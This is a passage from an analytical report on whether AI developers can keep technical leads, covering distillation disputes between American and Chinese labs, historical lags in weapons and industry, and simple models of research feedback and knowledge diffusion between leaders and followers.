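The most valuable material for training a student model is the original model's reasoning, the text it writes while working on a problem, because this shows each step. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its reasoning models from users from the start, and other American developers have since restricted access to theirs, so a follower sees the solution without most of the steps that led to it.

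Developers' accusations have grown along with these restrictions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating Anthropic's terms of service by collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation and blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That month, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

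The counts come from the accusing companies and measure how much data followers collected, not how much they gained from it. The accusers and the accused each have an obvious interest in their own account of the gains. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not put a precise figure on them. Moonshot credits changes to its own architecture for Kimi K3's performance. People familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

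The history of the gap gives some support to the Chinese account. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, shows the US-China gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by November. Chinese developers had passed GPT-4 by spring 2024, whereas the agencies date the campaigns to "at least late 2024". Much of the catching up seems to have come before the documented copying, and the gap widened while the copying continued. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, though, and SCSP cautions that scores alone cannot separate a developer's own progress from what it copied.

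### Is the crackdown a test of how much followers copied?

If followers depend heavily on distillation, they should slow down once leaders prevent it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that new measures have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. With the same effort, a distiller would now need between ten months and eight years to collect what it used to collect in a month. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that the figures come from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and that the company doesn't know how long the measures will work. The measures are also expensive, since Anthropic says it has given up trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

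Signs of a slowdown soon followed. Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing GLM-5.5, its next flagship. One of The Business Times's anonymous sources blamed the delay partly on the safeguards, and another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot.

But on 19 November a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power overseas, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. If a model is late in 2027, either policy could be the cause. Z.ai's training was evidently behind schedule before the rule took effect, so the rule is unlikely to have caused the first part of that delay. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November, and claims that a new design lets it match models about three or four times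 its size. If independent tests confirm this, it would be progress of Z.ai's own.

Followers have also found other models to distill. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers turned to Google's models, and Moonshot has reportedly begun to use Meta's as well. Because the crackdown has so far deprived followers only of their preferred sources, the effect of losing distillation altogether remains untested.

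The most direct estimate comes from inside DeepSeek, at third hand. According to SBS's *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, a Korean account of reporting by The Information, a source said that some at the company expected its lag behind the best American model to grow from between three and six months to nine months if developers blocked distillation completely. By that estimate, distillation shortens DeepSeek's lag by three to six months. That is a large difference in a fast-moving market, but a developer that would be only nine months behind without distillation must be doing most of the development work itself.

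A better test would follow several releases by developers that have plenty of chips but face the same restrictions on distillation. If these developers kept pace while the Chinese ones fell behind, the chip shortage would be a more likely cause than the restrictions.

### Can secrecy keep a lead now?

There is a good case that secrecy can hold followers back more today than it did in the past. GPT-3's abilities spread at a time when developers described their methods in detail. Now a follower learns little from papers, sees little of a model's reasoning and gets fewer answers to train on. Much of a current model's quality probably comes from many small decisions about data and rewards, each adjusted to suit the others, which nobody can work out from the model's answers. A follower could find them by experiment, but would need chips to do so. Because several routes are narrowing at once, followers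 can no longer make up for the loss of one by using another, so they may lose more than the record of any single route suggests.

The main evidence against this is that American developers catch up with one another. The large distillation campaigns that agencies and companies have described were Chinese. Yet other companies, mostly American, have typically matched OpenAI's record-setting models within 108 days, although they kept their methods secret from one another. They do hire one another's staff, and they have the compute to test many ideas.

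A rival can catch up with the leader without finding all the same ideas. Suppose the leader has 20 secret improvements that each make training 5 per cent more efficient. Together they make it about 2.7 times as efficient. A rival that finds ten of these and ten others of the same size gets the same gain.

Keeping methods secret for longer extends a developer's lead less than one might expect. Suppose the leader makes all the field's progress in methods, which is a generous assumption for the leader, and that this progress multiplies efficiency by 2.8 a year. If a rival with equal compute learns each method six months late, the leader's methods are always about 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's. With compute growing fivefold a year, the rival is a little over two months behind. If every secret lasted a year, the lag would be about four and a half months.

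A follower whose compute grows more slowly than the leader's falls further behind each year, even if it learns every method immediately. Secrecy makes this worse, because the follower has to use some of its scarce chips to rediscover what the leader already knows. The crackdown on distillation is therefore likely to matter more for the gap between American and Chinese developers than for the gaps among American developers.

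## How long did technical leads last in other industries and in weapons programmes?

Rivals have usually matched new industrial products within a few years, and the Cold War superpowers matched most of each other's strategic technologies within five. A few leads have lasted much longer. In 2010 the Dutch company ASML shipped its first prototype of the machine used to make the most advanced chips, and no other company sells one. Such leads lasted mainly where followers needed skills learned only through practice, a large network of specialised suppliers, and years of expensive trial and error. Secrecy alone rarely explains leads this long.

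### How quickly industrial know-how spreads

Surveys of ordinary products are a better place to start than individual historical cases, which are easy to find for either side. In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published data on 48 new products from American makers of chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that, on average, imitators spent about 65 per cent as much as the innovator and took about 70 per cent as long, counting from the first research to the start of sales. Rivals had copied 34 of the products, and the figures for the other 14 are the innovators' estimates.

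Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half, imitation took either less than 40 per cent of the innovator's time or more than 100 per cent. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original work. In many of these cases the innovator had long experience of making related products, and rivals could not get that know-how from a patent.

Patents gave limited protection. Within four years, rivals had imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products. A patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 per cent, but the figure was about 30 per cent in drugs and about 7 per cent in electronics and machinery. For two products, a patent would have helped imitators by requiring the company to disclose what it was keeping secret. In a survey by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), research managers across American industry rated patents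 well below a head start and production experience as ways to protect an innovation.

Rivals also learn about new products early. In a separate survey published in 1985, Mansfield asked 100 American firms how quickly information reaches competitors. On average, rivals knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

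The two surveys together show that a rival can finish close behind even when imitation is slow, if news of the project leaks early. Suppose a company takes three years to develop a product and a rival needs 70 per cent of that time, or 25 months. If the rival starts when the product goes on sale, it will be 25 months behind. If it hears of the project after 15 months and starts at once, it will finish only four months behind. The four-month figure is probably too low, because a company that starts early has less to copy and will make more of its own mistakes.

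Firms can also learn how something works well before they are able to use it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how long firms take to build on one another's work. The typical lag is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology, several times the one year in which Mansfield's firms learned the details of a new product.

Later research suggests that leading firms, as a group, now keep their lead for longer. *The Best versus the Rest* (2016), by the OECD economists Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, compared the most productive 5 per cent of firms in each industry with the others. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by nearly 3 per cent a year at the leading firms and by less than 1 per cent elsewhere. One explanation is that methods now spread more slowly from the best firms to the rest. The study selects the top 5 per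 cent afresh each year, so the leading group can pull away from other firms while its members keep overtaking one another. American AI developers may similarly stay ahead of most of the world as a group without any one of them staying far ahead of the others.

### The atomic bomb and other strategic races

Governments try harder than companies to keep secrets, and their rivals try harder to catch up. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six technologies that mattered to the United States and the Soviet Union for military or symbolic reasons, and estimates for each how long the second country took to match the first.

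| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic (fission) bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen (fusion) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
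| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

As with AI models, the lag depends on what counts as catching up. Bostrom's table dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953, but that test used a more limited design. The lag of 36 months fits the test of November 1955, when the Soviet Union first exploded a two-stage bomb like the American one. The first American in space, in May 1961, did not reach orbit. If only an orbital flight counts, the American lag grows from one month to ten. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, so it led that race if the race was to test one rather than deploy one.

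Both countries had been developing large rockets since the 1940s, and nobody could have built a satellite launcher from nothing in four months. The short lags therefore reflect which of two mature programmes finished first, rather than fast copying. The same is true of many leads in AI, such as the 16 days between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5.

The atomic bomb is a better test of how long a follower needs to catch up. The United States exploded the first one in July 1945, and within weeks everyone knew that it worked. In August the American government published a general account of the project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, also gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium design, which the first Soviet bomb followed closely. Even with this help, the Soviet Union did not test that bomb until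 August 1949, about four years after the American test.

The hardest part was producing the plutonium, which required uranium mines, reactors and chemical plants on an industrial scale. The American project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, mostly construction workers and plant operators. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without help from spies, which would mean that espionage saved it two or three years.

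Britain's experience also shows that knowledge was not the main obstacle. British scientists had worked on the American bomb, but Britain did not test its own until 1952. The United States had stopped sharing nuclear information in 1946, and Britain had much less money and industry to spare than the Soviet Union.

Bostrom's best example of an idea that needs no factory is public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. British government cryptographers discovered two of its central methods in the early 1970s and kept them secret. The secret did not leak, but the British had the methods to themselves for only a few years because academic researchers independently discovered them and published one in 1976 and the other in 1978.

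Much longer monopolies existed when societies had little contact. China kept silk production to itself for more than 2,000 years and made revealing the technique punishable by death. Modern rivals know much about each other's work, and their researchers often train at the same universities. Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategic technologies, but six races between two superpowers are a narrow sample, because both sides had the resources to catch up and badly wanted to.

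### Why jet fighters are harder to copy than battleships

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that military technology has become harder to imitate since the early twentieth century, even though information now travels much more easily. They compare Germany's response to a British battleship with China's response to an American fighter.

In 1906 Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship with turbine engines and a main armament of only big guns. It had the firepower of two or three older battleships and made every existing one obsolete. Germany had been building its own warships for little more than ten years, and the head of its navy had discouraged research on turbines and ignored reports about the new British design. Even so, Germany had comparable ships within three to five years and moved ahead in some components.

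German shipyards could draw on the rest of German industry. The steelmaker Krupp already made excellent armour, and chemical companies supplied better propellant for the guns. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shots and 2.3 per cent of German ones hit their targets.

The American F-22, which entered service in 2005, has been much harder to match. It is difficult to detect by radar and can fly faster than sound for long periods without wasting fuel. China had far better access to foreign technology than Germany had, through trade, joint research, and the theft of digital files. Its economy was also growing much faster. Yet Gilli and Gilli found that twenty years after China began its stealth fighter programme, its aircraft was still inferior to the F-22.

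They attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. More parts mean more ways for one part to interfere with another. A machine with 300 parts has about 45,000 possible pairs, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find those that do. Tolerances are also very small. On one stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch made it visible to radar.

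Much of the knowledge needed to solve such problems is tacit, meaning people can use it but cannot fully write it down. An engineer with thirty years' experience may see that one design will be easier to manufacture than another without being able to explain exactly why. This knowledge is also spread across many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a later American fighter, so hiring or kidnapping one of them would give a rival only a small part of it.

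The United States once lost some of this knowledge itself. In the 1990s and again in 2005, it tried to reproduce a material code-named Fogbank that it had made for nuclear warheads in the 1980s. Few records of the process survived, and nearly everyone who knew it had retired or left. The work took ten years and cost more than $90 million.

Jet engine technology has sometimes been hard to transfer even when the seller was willing. Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues report in *Powering Proliferation* that Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to produce its Spey engine in 1976. Planners expected production of the Chinese version to start in about ten years, but the line did not produce homegrown engines until 2013. China later studied Russian engines and obtained American trade secrets through spies, with limited success. Holderness and colleagues estimate that Chinese jet engines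 have historically lagged by about 30 years.

China did much better with less demanding products. Its marine turbines, which use similar but simpler technology, took about 15 years. FlightGlobal quotes a 2024 Pentagon report that described China as "quickly approaching US standards" in uncrewed aircraft. *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) raises a similar objection to Gilli and Gilli. Many industrial countries can build cruise and ballistic missiles, and whether they do seems to depend more on political choices than on complexity. The long lags are therefore a feature of the hardest products and are weak evidence about modern weapons in general.

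Even the lead in engines has begun to shrink. In January 2026 a Chinese manufacturer published pictures of its J-20 stealth fighter with what appear to be WS-15 engines, according to Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026). 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* (2026) reports that the WS-15 should, on paper, be more powerful than the F-22's engine but has yet to prove reliable. Steve Russell, an executive at the American engine maker GE Aerospace, said in September 2025 that Chinese engines run for hundreds of hours before an overhaul and American ones for thousands. His company was competing for government money to develop new engines, so he had reason to present the lead as both real and under threat. If he is right, China has matched the power of the F-22's engine about twenty years after that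 aircraft entered service, but Chinese engines still run only about a tenth as long before an overhaul.

Slow feedback probably explains part of that difference. A manufacturer may have to run an engine for 4,000 hours, or more than five months without a break, to learn whether it will last that long. If a part fails near the end, the engineers change it and start again. A rival that steals the drawings in a day may still have to spend years repeating these tests.

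### How ASML pulled ahead in chipmaking

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns, and chipmakers need the finest patterns for advanced AI chips. In 1995 two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, had 74 per cent of the world market between them. Both also made cameras and had decades of experience with lenses.

ASML had overtaken Nikon and Canon by the first half of 2002, when it held 45 per cent of the market to their 31 and 20. It had recently bought an American competitor. Its new machines also had two wafer platforms, so they could carry out two stages of the work at once on different wafers. The analyst Malcolm Penn told Tech Monitor that this doubled productivity and that Nikon and Canon "have never caught up".

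The companies then had to decide how to print finer patterns. The best machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and much of the industry planned to move to 157. The alternative was immersion, which keeps the 193-nanometre light but puts water between the lens and the wafer. Water shortens the wavelength to about 134 nanometres, so immersion could print finer patterns than 157-nanometre light. According to *The Globalized Industry*, an online history of chipmaking, ASML bet on immersion and Nikon did not. ASML's *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law* says the Dutch company Philips, a long-standing research partner, contributed an idea from its work on optical discs. ASML had a working prototype by autumn 2003, and the industry soon changed its plans.

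This bet gave ASML a head start but no monopoly, because Nikon went on to build immersion machines too. ASML still kept its lead over Nikon, which knew the technique and had patents on it. According to *The Globalized Industry*, ASML's market share rose to 67 per cent by 2009. Nikon claimed to own the basic technique and sued ASML and the German lens maker Zeiss, according to EEJournal's *Nikon vs. ASML*. The companies settled in 2019 and agreed to license patents to each other.

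ASML got its monopoly from the next step, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass and air absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The idea came from outside ASML. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), an article for the company's website, traces the first EUV images to the Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita in the mid-1980s, and American and Dutch laboratories soon began to explore the idea. ASML shipped its first prototype in 2010 and bought a maker of light sources in 2013 to speed up the work. Nikon gave up on EUV around 2014, and ASML received its first large orders for production machines in 2016.

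The principle was publicly known throughout those thirty years, but followers stayed behind because they would have had to spend billions on development with no certainty of success, and then share a small market with a company that already had a working machine. They would also have needed specialised suppliers. The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* cites an estimate that a Chinese competitor would have to replicate a network of more than 5,000 specialised companies.

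A strongly motivated competitor may eventually overcome these obstacles. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Canon is trying to avoid the obstacles with nanoimprint lithography, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer. Fortune (2024) reports that Canon worked on this for more than a decade and says its machines cost much less than ASML's and use much less power. If chipmakers adopt them for the finest patterns, ASML will lose part of its lead to a different technique, even though nobody has copied its EUV machines.

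### When everyone adopts the same standard

A technology can also stay dominant because people have already adopted it, which economists call lock-in. In the best-known model of lock-in, which W. Brian Arthur published in 1989, customers choose one after another between two technologies. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for instance because more software becomes available for it.

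Suppose that half the customers prefer technology A by 5 points, half prefer technology B by 5 points, and each existing user of a technology adds 1 point to its value. At first, all customers buy the one they prefer. But they arrive in random order, so one technology eventually gets 6 users ahead by chance, after an average of 36 purchases. From then on, every customer buys the leader, even those who would otherwise have preferred the other technology, and the losing technology never recovers.

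The winner may also be the worse of the two. Suppose that A starts at 10 points and gains 1 point for every ten users, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. If each had the same number of users, B would be better once that number passed 30. But if customers consider only their own benefit, the first chooses A, and so does everyone else, because nobody wants to be among B's first users.

The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. The world therefore kept a layout from the 1870s even though a better one, the Dvorak keyboard, had been available since the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments in which retrained typists soon worked fast enough to recover the cost of their training.

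Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy's tests had poor controls and that August Dvorak, who had patented the rival keyboard, had probably been involved in them. In a more careful test in 1956, QWERTY typists who received extra training did at least as well as those who had switched to Dvorak's keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that the evidence for its superiority was weak. Their findings undermine the most famous example of lock-in to an inferior product, but do not rule out such lock-in.

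The QWERTY layout has lasted for 150 years without keeping any company ahead, because any manufacturer could build a typewriter with it. Remington, which introduced the layout, soon had strong competitors. Who could use the layout therefore matters more to the question of lasting leads than how good it was.

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. Customers could move to a larger model without rewriting their software, whereas switching to a competitor's incompatible machine would have meant rewriting all of it. This gave IBM more market power, but the standard also helped rivals. Gene Amdahl, who had led the design of the System/360 architecture, left IBM in 1970, and five years later his new company sold a computer that ran IBM's software faster than IBM's own machines.

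The Soviet Union copied the System/360 as well. Soviet engineers had produced good original computers, including the BESM-6, which could perform about a million operations a second. But the country had several designs that could not run each other's programs, and each had little software. In 1967 the government decided to build a new family of computers compatible with IBM's, which would give users access to the largest collection of programs in the world.

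The first Soviet copies of IBM's System/360 computers went into production in 1972, seven years after IBM began to deliver the originals. By then IBM was already selling their successors. The Soviet designers had copied the set of instructions that programs use, but they had to build the circuits and disk drives with their own industry's components, which were worse than IBM's. Critics blame the decision to copy IBM for the country's later weakness in computing. The Soviet Union certainly lost some of its own expertise as a result, but original designs would have depended on the same poor components.

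The decision also meant that Soviet designers usually had to wait for IBM's next design before they could copy it. A follower that copies each generation stays behind by at least the time it needs to reproduce it. Soviet engineers largely gave up the chance, however small, of finding something better through technical divergence in exchange for software.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

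AI methods are more like public-key cryptography than jet engines. A skilled researcher can often describe a new method in a few pages, and another can test it on a small model within days or weeks. Rivals usually work on similar problems at the same time, so they can often find the method without a leak. The companies that catch up with OpenAI within about 108 days are faster than most of the imitators Mansfield studied, probably because they are already well into their own projects when OpenAI releases a model.

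Training a frontier model also requires tacit knowledge, but a few people can carry much of it to another company. A tiny defect can destroy a jet engine, whereas a slightly worse choice of training text usually makes a model only slightly worse. A company that copies most of the details correctly therefore gets most of the benefit.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this contrast. Gilli and Gilli name software as the main source of delays in advanced weapons, so a product made of code can still be hard to copy. The F-35 contains 5.6 million lines of code, and a small mistake in them can ground the aircraft. AI systems may also become less tolerant of error as people use them for longer tasks, and followers may then need more of the slow testing that protects engine makers.

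Trial and error also costs more as models grow, because the benefits of some methods appear only in large experiments. Followers without enough chips are the most likely to stay behind, much as countries without a uranium industry could do little with a bomb design.

A trained model is easier to copy than any of the physical products in these cases. Someone who steals the drawings of an engine still has to learn how to build it, whereas a stolen model file is a finished product that already contains the results of the tacit knowledge used in training. Most leads in advanced manufacturing survive a theft, but a theft might end a lead in one particular model in less than a day.

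Patents are unlikely to protect AI developers for long. In Mansfield's survey, they raised the cost of imitation in electronics by only about 7 per cent. A developer would also struggle to detect infringement by rivals that keep their methods secret. Patents require disclosure too, so a company that wants to keep a training method secret has good reason not to apply for one.

Lock-in is more likely to help suppliers than to create a gap between developers. Programmers have spent years writing AI software for Nvidia's chips with its CUDA tools, which makes it hard to switch to another supplier. But most large developers can buy those chips, and Google also designs its own. Anyone may use the transformer architecture. The more the industry adapts its chips and software to it, the harder it becomes for a different architecture to compete, which tends to keep developers similar.

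Leads in the AI industry are likely to last longest in chips. Manufacturing AI chips takes tacit knowledge, thousands of suppliers and years of costly trial and error, and ASML's combination of all three has helped it keep a monopoly on EUV machines. This monopoly doesn't give any American AI developer a lead over the others, because ASML sells to several chipmakers that produce chips for competing developers. It can give some countries a lead over others, because governments can block sales. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, which is partly why Chinese AI developers have less compute, whatever methods they use.

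## Can AI that does AI research turn a short lead into a lasting one?

AI that does AI research can quickly widen the capability gap between a leader and its followers, but it does much less to lengthen the calendar lag. A follower that gets equally good AI three months after the leader also gets the same research help three months later, so it can stay three months behind. The lag grows only if something slows the follower relative to the leader, for example if the follower has fewer chips, learns less from the leader than before, or gives up.

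### How the feedback works

Better models help researchers find better methods, which in turn produce better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* breaks this loop into three links: how much extra research effort improves methods, how much better methods raise capability, and how much more capable AI adds to research effort. Each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1 per cent. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop.

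If the product is 0.5, an improvement of 1 per cent leads to another of 0.5 per cent, then 0.25, and so on, and the total approaches 2 per cent. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress keeps accelerating even if the developer adds no staff or chips. Automating all of the research would not guarantee this acceleration, because the difficulty of finding good ideas might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

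*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold and adds a delay. A new method speeds up later research only after the developer has tested it, trained a model with it and started using that model for research. The length of this cycle limits how quickly the feedback can build, however fast the research becomes. If each improvement led to one twice as large in the next cycle, and a cycle took six months, the size of the improvements could double only every six months.

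*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that small differences in technical skill between developers could become large differences in capability and power. This could happen even if the trailing developers stay the same number of months behind, because a constant lag means a growing capability gap when progress accelerates. For example, if two developers both double their capability every six months, the gap between them also doubles every six months.

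The gap may also shrink again. In Burtsev's model, progress within one paradigm becomes harder as developers use up its possibilities, so even strong feedback eventually fades. His most extreme scenario cuts the time between the thresholds representing human-level and superhuman AI from 72 years to about five months, after which progress slows sharply. A follower three months behind on that path would trail by a large margin for a few months, then close most of the gap as the leader slowed. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they are not a forecast.

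### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

In a 2019 essay republished by AI Impacts, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a gradual takeoff with many competing developers. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between about four months and three years should give as large an advantage as 30 years did then.

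He used a simple model to show that one project could get that far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Each project can use its own secret ideas and everything that anyone has published, so the leader only needs more secret ideas than any single rival. Having more ideas also helps it discover new ones, so its lead in ideas grows.

Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the takeoff. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, and he doubted that they would speed up 10 or 100 times just because research did. He also thought that investors would support a secretive company for several years, as DeepMind's parent company had supported DeepMind while it lost money. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive advantage in such a takeoff.

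He later withdrew the argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 more secret ideas than its rival, and the rival discovers 30 a year. The rival needs three years to reach the leader's present total. If everyone makes discoveries ten times as fast, it needs less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 more ideas than its rival.

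Kokotajlo compares the developers to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. This assumes that every project relies only on its own ideas. If most ideas are public, they act like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the time between them shrinks.

He supposes that the leader makes 10 per cent of its discoveries itself and gets 90 per cent from public research. In a simple example, the leader used to gain 10 points a year and its rival was 10 points, or one year, behind. Progress then becomes ten times as fast. The leader now gains 90 points a year from public research and 10 from its own, while the rival gains 90 from public research and 9 from its own. After a year the gap has grown from 10 points to 11, but the leader now covers 11 points in about six weeks.

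Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. But he thought a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

Two objections in the comments are still important. One reader asked whether power depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his model "a bit janky". The distinction matters most when developers share little, because the lead in ideas then grows while the lead in time stays the same. Another reader argued that if research speeds up but spying, hiring and gossip do not, followers will learn a smaller share of the leader's discoveries before the leader moves on. Kokotajlo agreed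 that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough.

### What happens when the follower learns from the leader

How much slow leaks would help depends on how much the follower relies on them. Gan models the follower's progress with two terms:

follower's speed = own research + δ × capability gap

The first term grows with the follower's compute and the capability of its own AI, so the follower benefits from research feedback too. The second term is diffusion, which closes a share δ of the gap each month. It is proportional to the gap because a follower that is further behind has more to learn from the leader.

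With constant speeds, the gap settles at the size where both developers advance equally fast:

capability gap = (leader's speed − follower's own research) / δ

Dividing by the leader's speed gives the lag:

calendar lag = (1 − follower's own research / leader's speed) / δ

The lag therefore depends on how fast the follower's research is relative to the leader's, and on diffusion. If both developers' research becomes ten times as fast, their relative speed stays the same, and so does the lag.

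The table applies these formulas to a simple case. The leader gains 1.2 points a month, close to the recent trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The follower gains 0.6 points a month from its own research, and diffusion closes 10 per cent of the gap each month.

| Case | Leader's speed (points a month) | Follower's own research (points a month) | Diffusion (share of gap a month) | Gap | Lag |
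|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 1.2 | 0.6 | 10% | 6 points | 5 months |
| All research ten times as fast | 12 | 6 | 10% | 60 points | 5 months |
| Research and diffusion ten times as fast | 12 | 6 | 100% | 6 points | 2 weeks |
| Only the leader's research ten times as fast | 12 | 0.6 | 10% | 114 points | 9.5 months |

The second case, with fast research and slow leaks, is close to what Kokotajlo first expected. In the third, knowledge spreads as fast as developers produce it, and the leader gains almost nothing from the acceleration except speed. If diffusion became only three times as fast, the gap would be 20 points and the lag about seven weeks.

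The last case favours the leader most, but it would probably not last. Suppose that research becomes ten times as fast for any developer that reaches a certain capability, and that the leader gets there first, with a lead of 6 points. The follower reaches that level about two and a half months later, when the leader is about 30 points ahead. This is sooner than its earlier five-month lag would suggest, because the follower has much more to learn from a leader that is further ahead. The follower's research then speeds up as well, the gap moves towards 60 points, and the lag moves back towards five months.

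The formula also implies that if diffusion closes 10 per cent of the gap every month, even a follower that does no research of its own will end up at most ten months behind. The leader can get a longer lead only by reducing diffusion. At the present pace, halving diffusion would double the gap to 12 points and the lag to ten months.

In Gan's full scenario, research can accelerate. The follower starts six months behind, and diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the gap a month, which accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. If the leader stopped advancing, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because diffusion weakens as the gap closes and the follower must close the last part mostly through its own research. With the leader's compute and no diffusion, a follower six months behind would need only 4.4 months.

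A pause also reduces the time a follower needs to catch up, even when the capability gap stays the same. Suppose both sides stop improving their AI for two years but keep adding chips. A follower that then secretly resumed work would catch up in less than six months, because it would have much more compute for research.

Gan chose the follower's research speed and the diffusion rate, rather than estimating them, to reproduce a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. Those two targets are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The chosen values imply that the follower's own research is as productive as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would make it, which seems low for a company that can train a model near the frontier. If real followers do more of their own research, secrecy will hold them back less than it does in Gan's model.

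Gan also keeps the diffusion rate constant throughout the takeoff. AI could raise the rate by helping followers test rumours and reverse-engineer rivals' products. It could also lower the rate if leaders use AI to protect their systems and to do work they would otherwise give to staff who might leave. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, although the lag in the table depends more on the diffusion rate than on the speed of research.

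### What a leader loses by sharing less

Secrecy can also slow the leader's own research, because rivals' improvements can help it. In Burtsev's model, several developers each have their own feedback loop and also benefit somewhat from the others' progress. Suppose that an improvement at either of two developers leads to further improvements 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.4 times as large at the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than 1, but they could together, because the total is 1.1.

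Burtsev compares three hypothetical closed laboratories with three that share freely. The closed ones gradually diverge, and the first of them takes 6.1 years to get from human-level to superhuman AI. The open ones do 20 per cent less research, but the first of them takes only 2.8 years. This result depends on Burtsev's assumption that the open laboratories benefit a great deal from one another, so it does not show that real companies would benefit as much. Still, a leader that isolates itself may stay ahead of each rival but progress more slowly than it would by sharing. It can avoid this slowdown by using what others publish, as American developers can with Chinese open-weight models, but only while they keep publishing.

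### When a follower gives up

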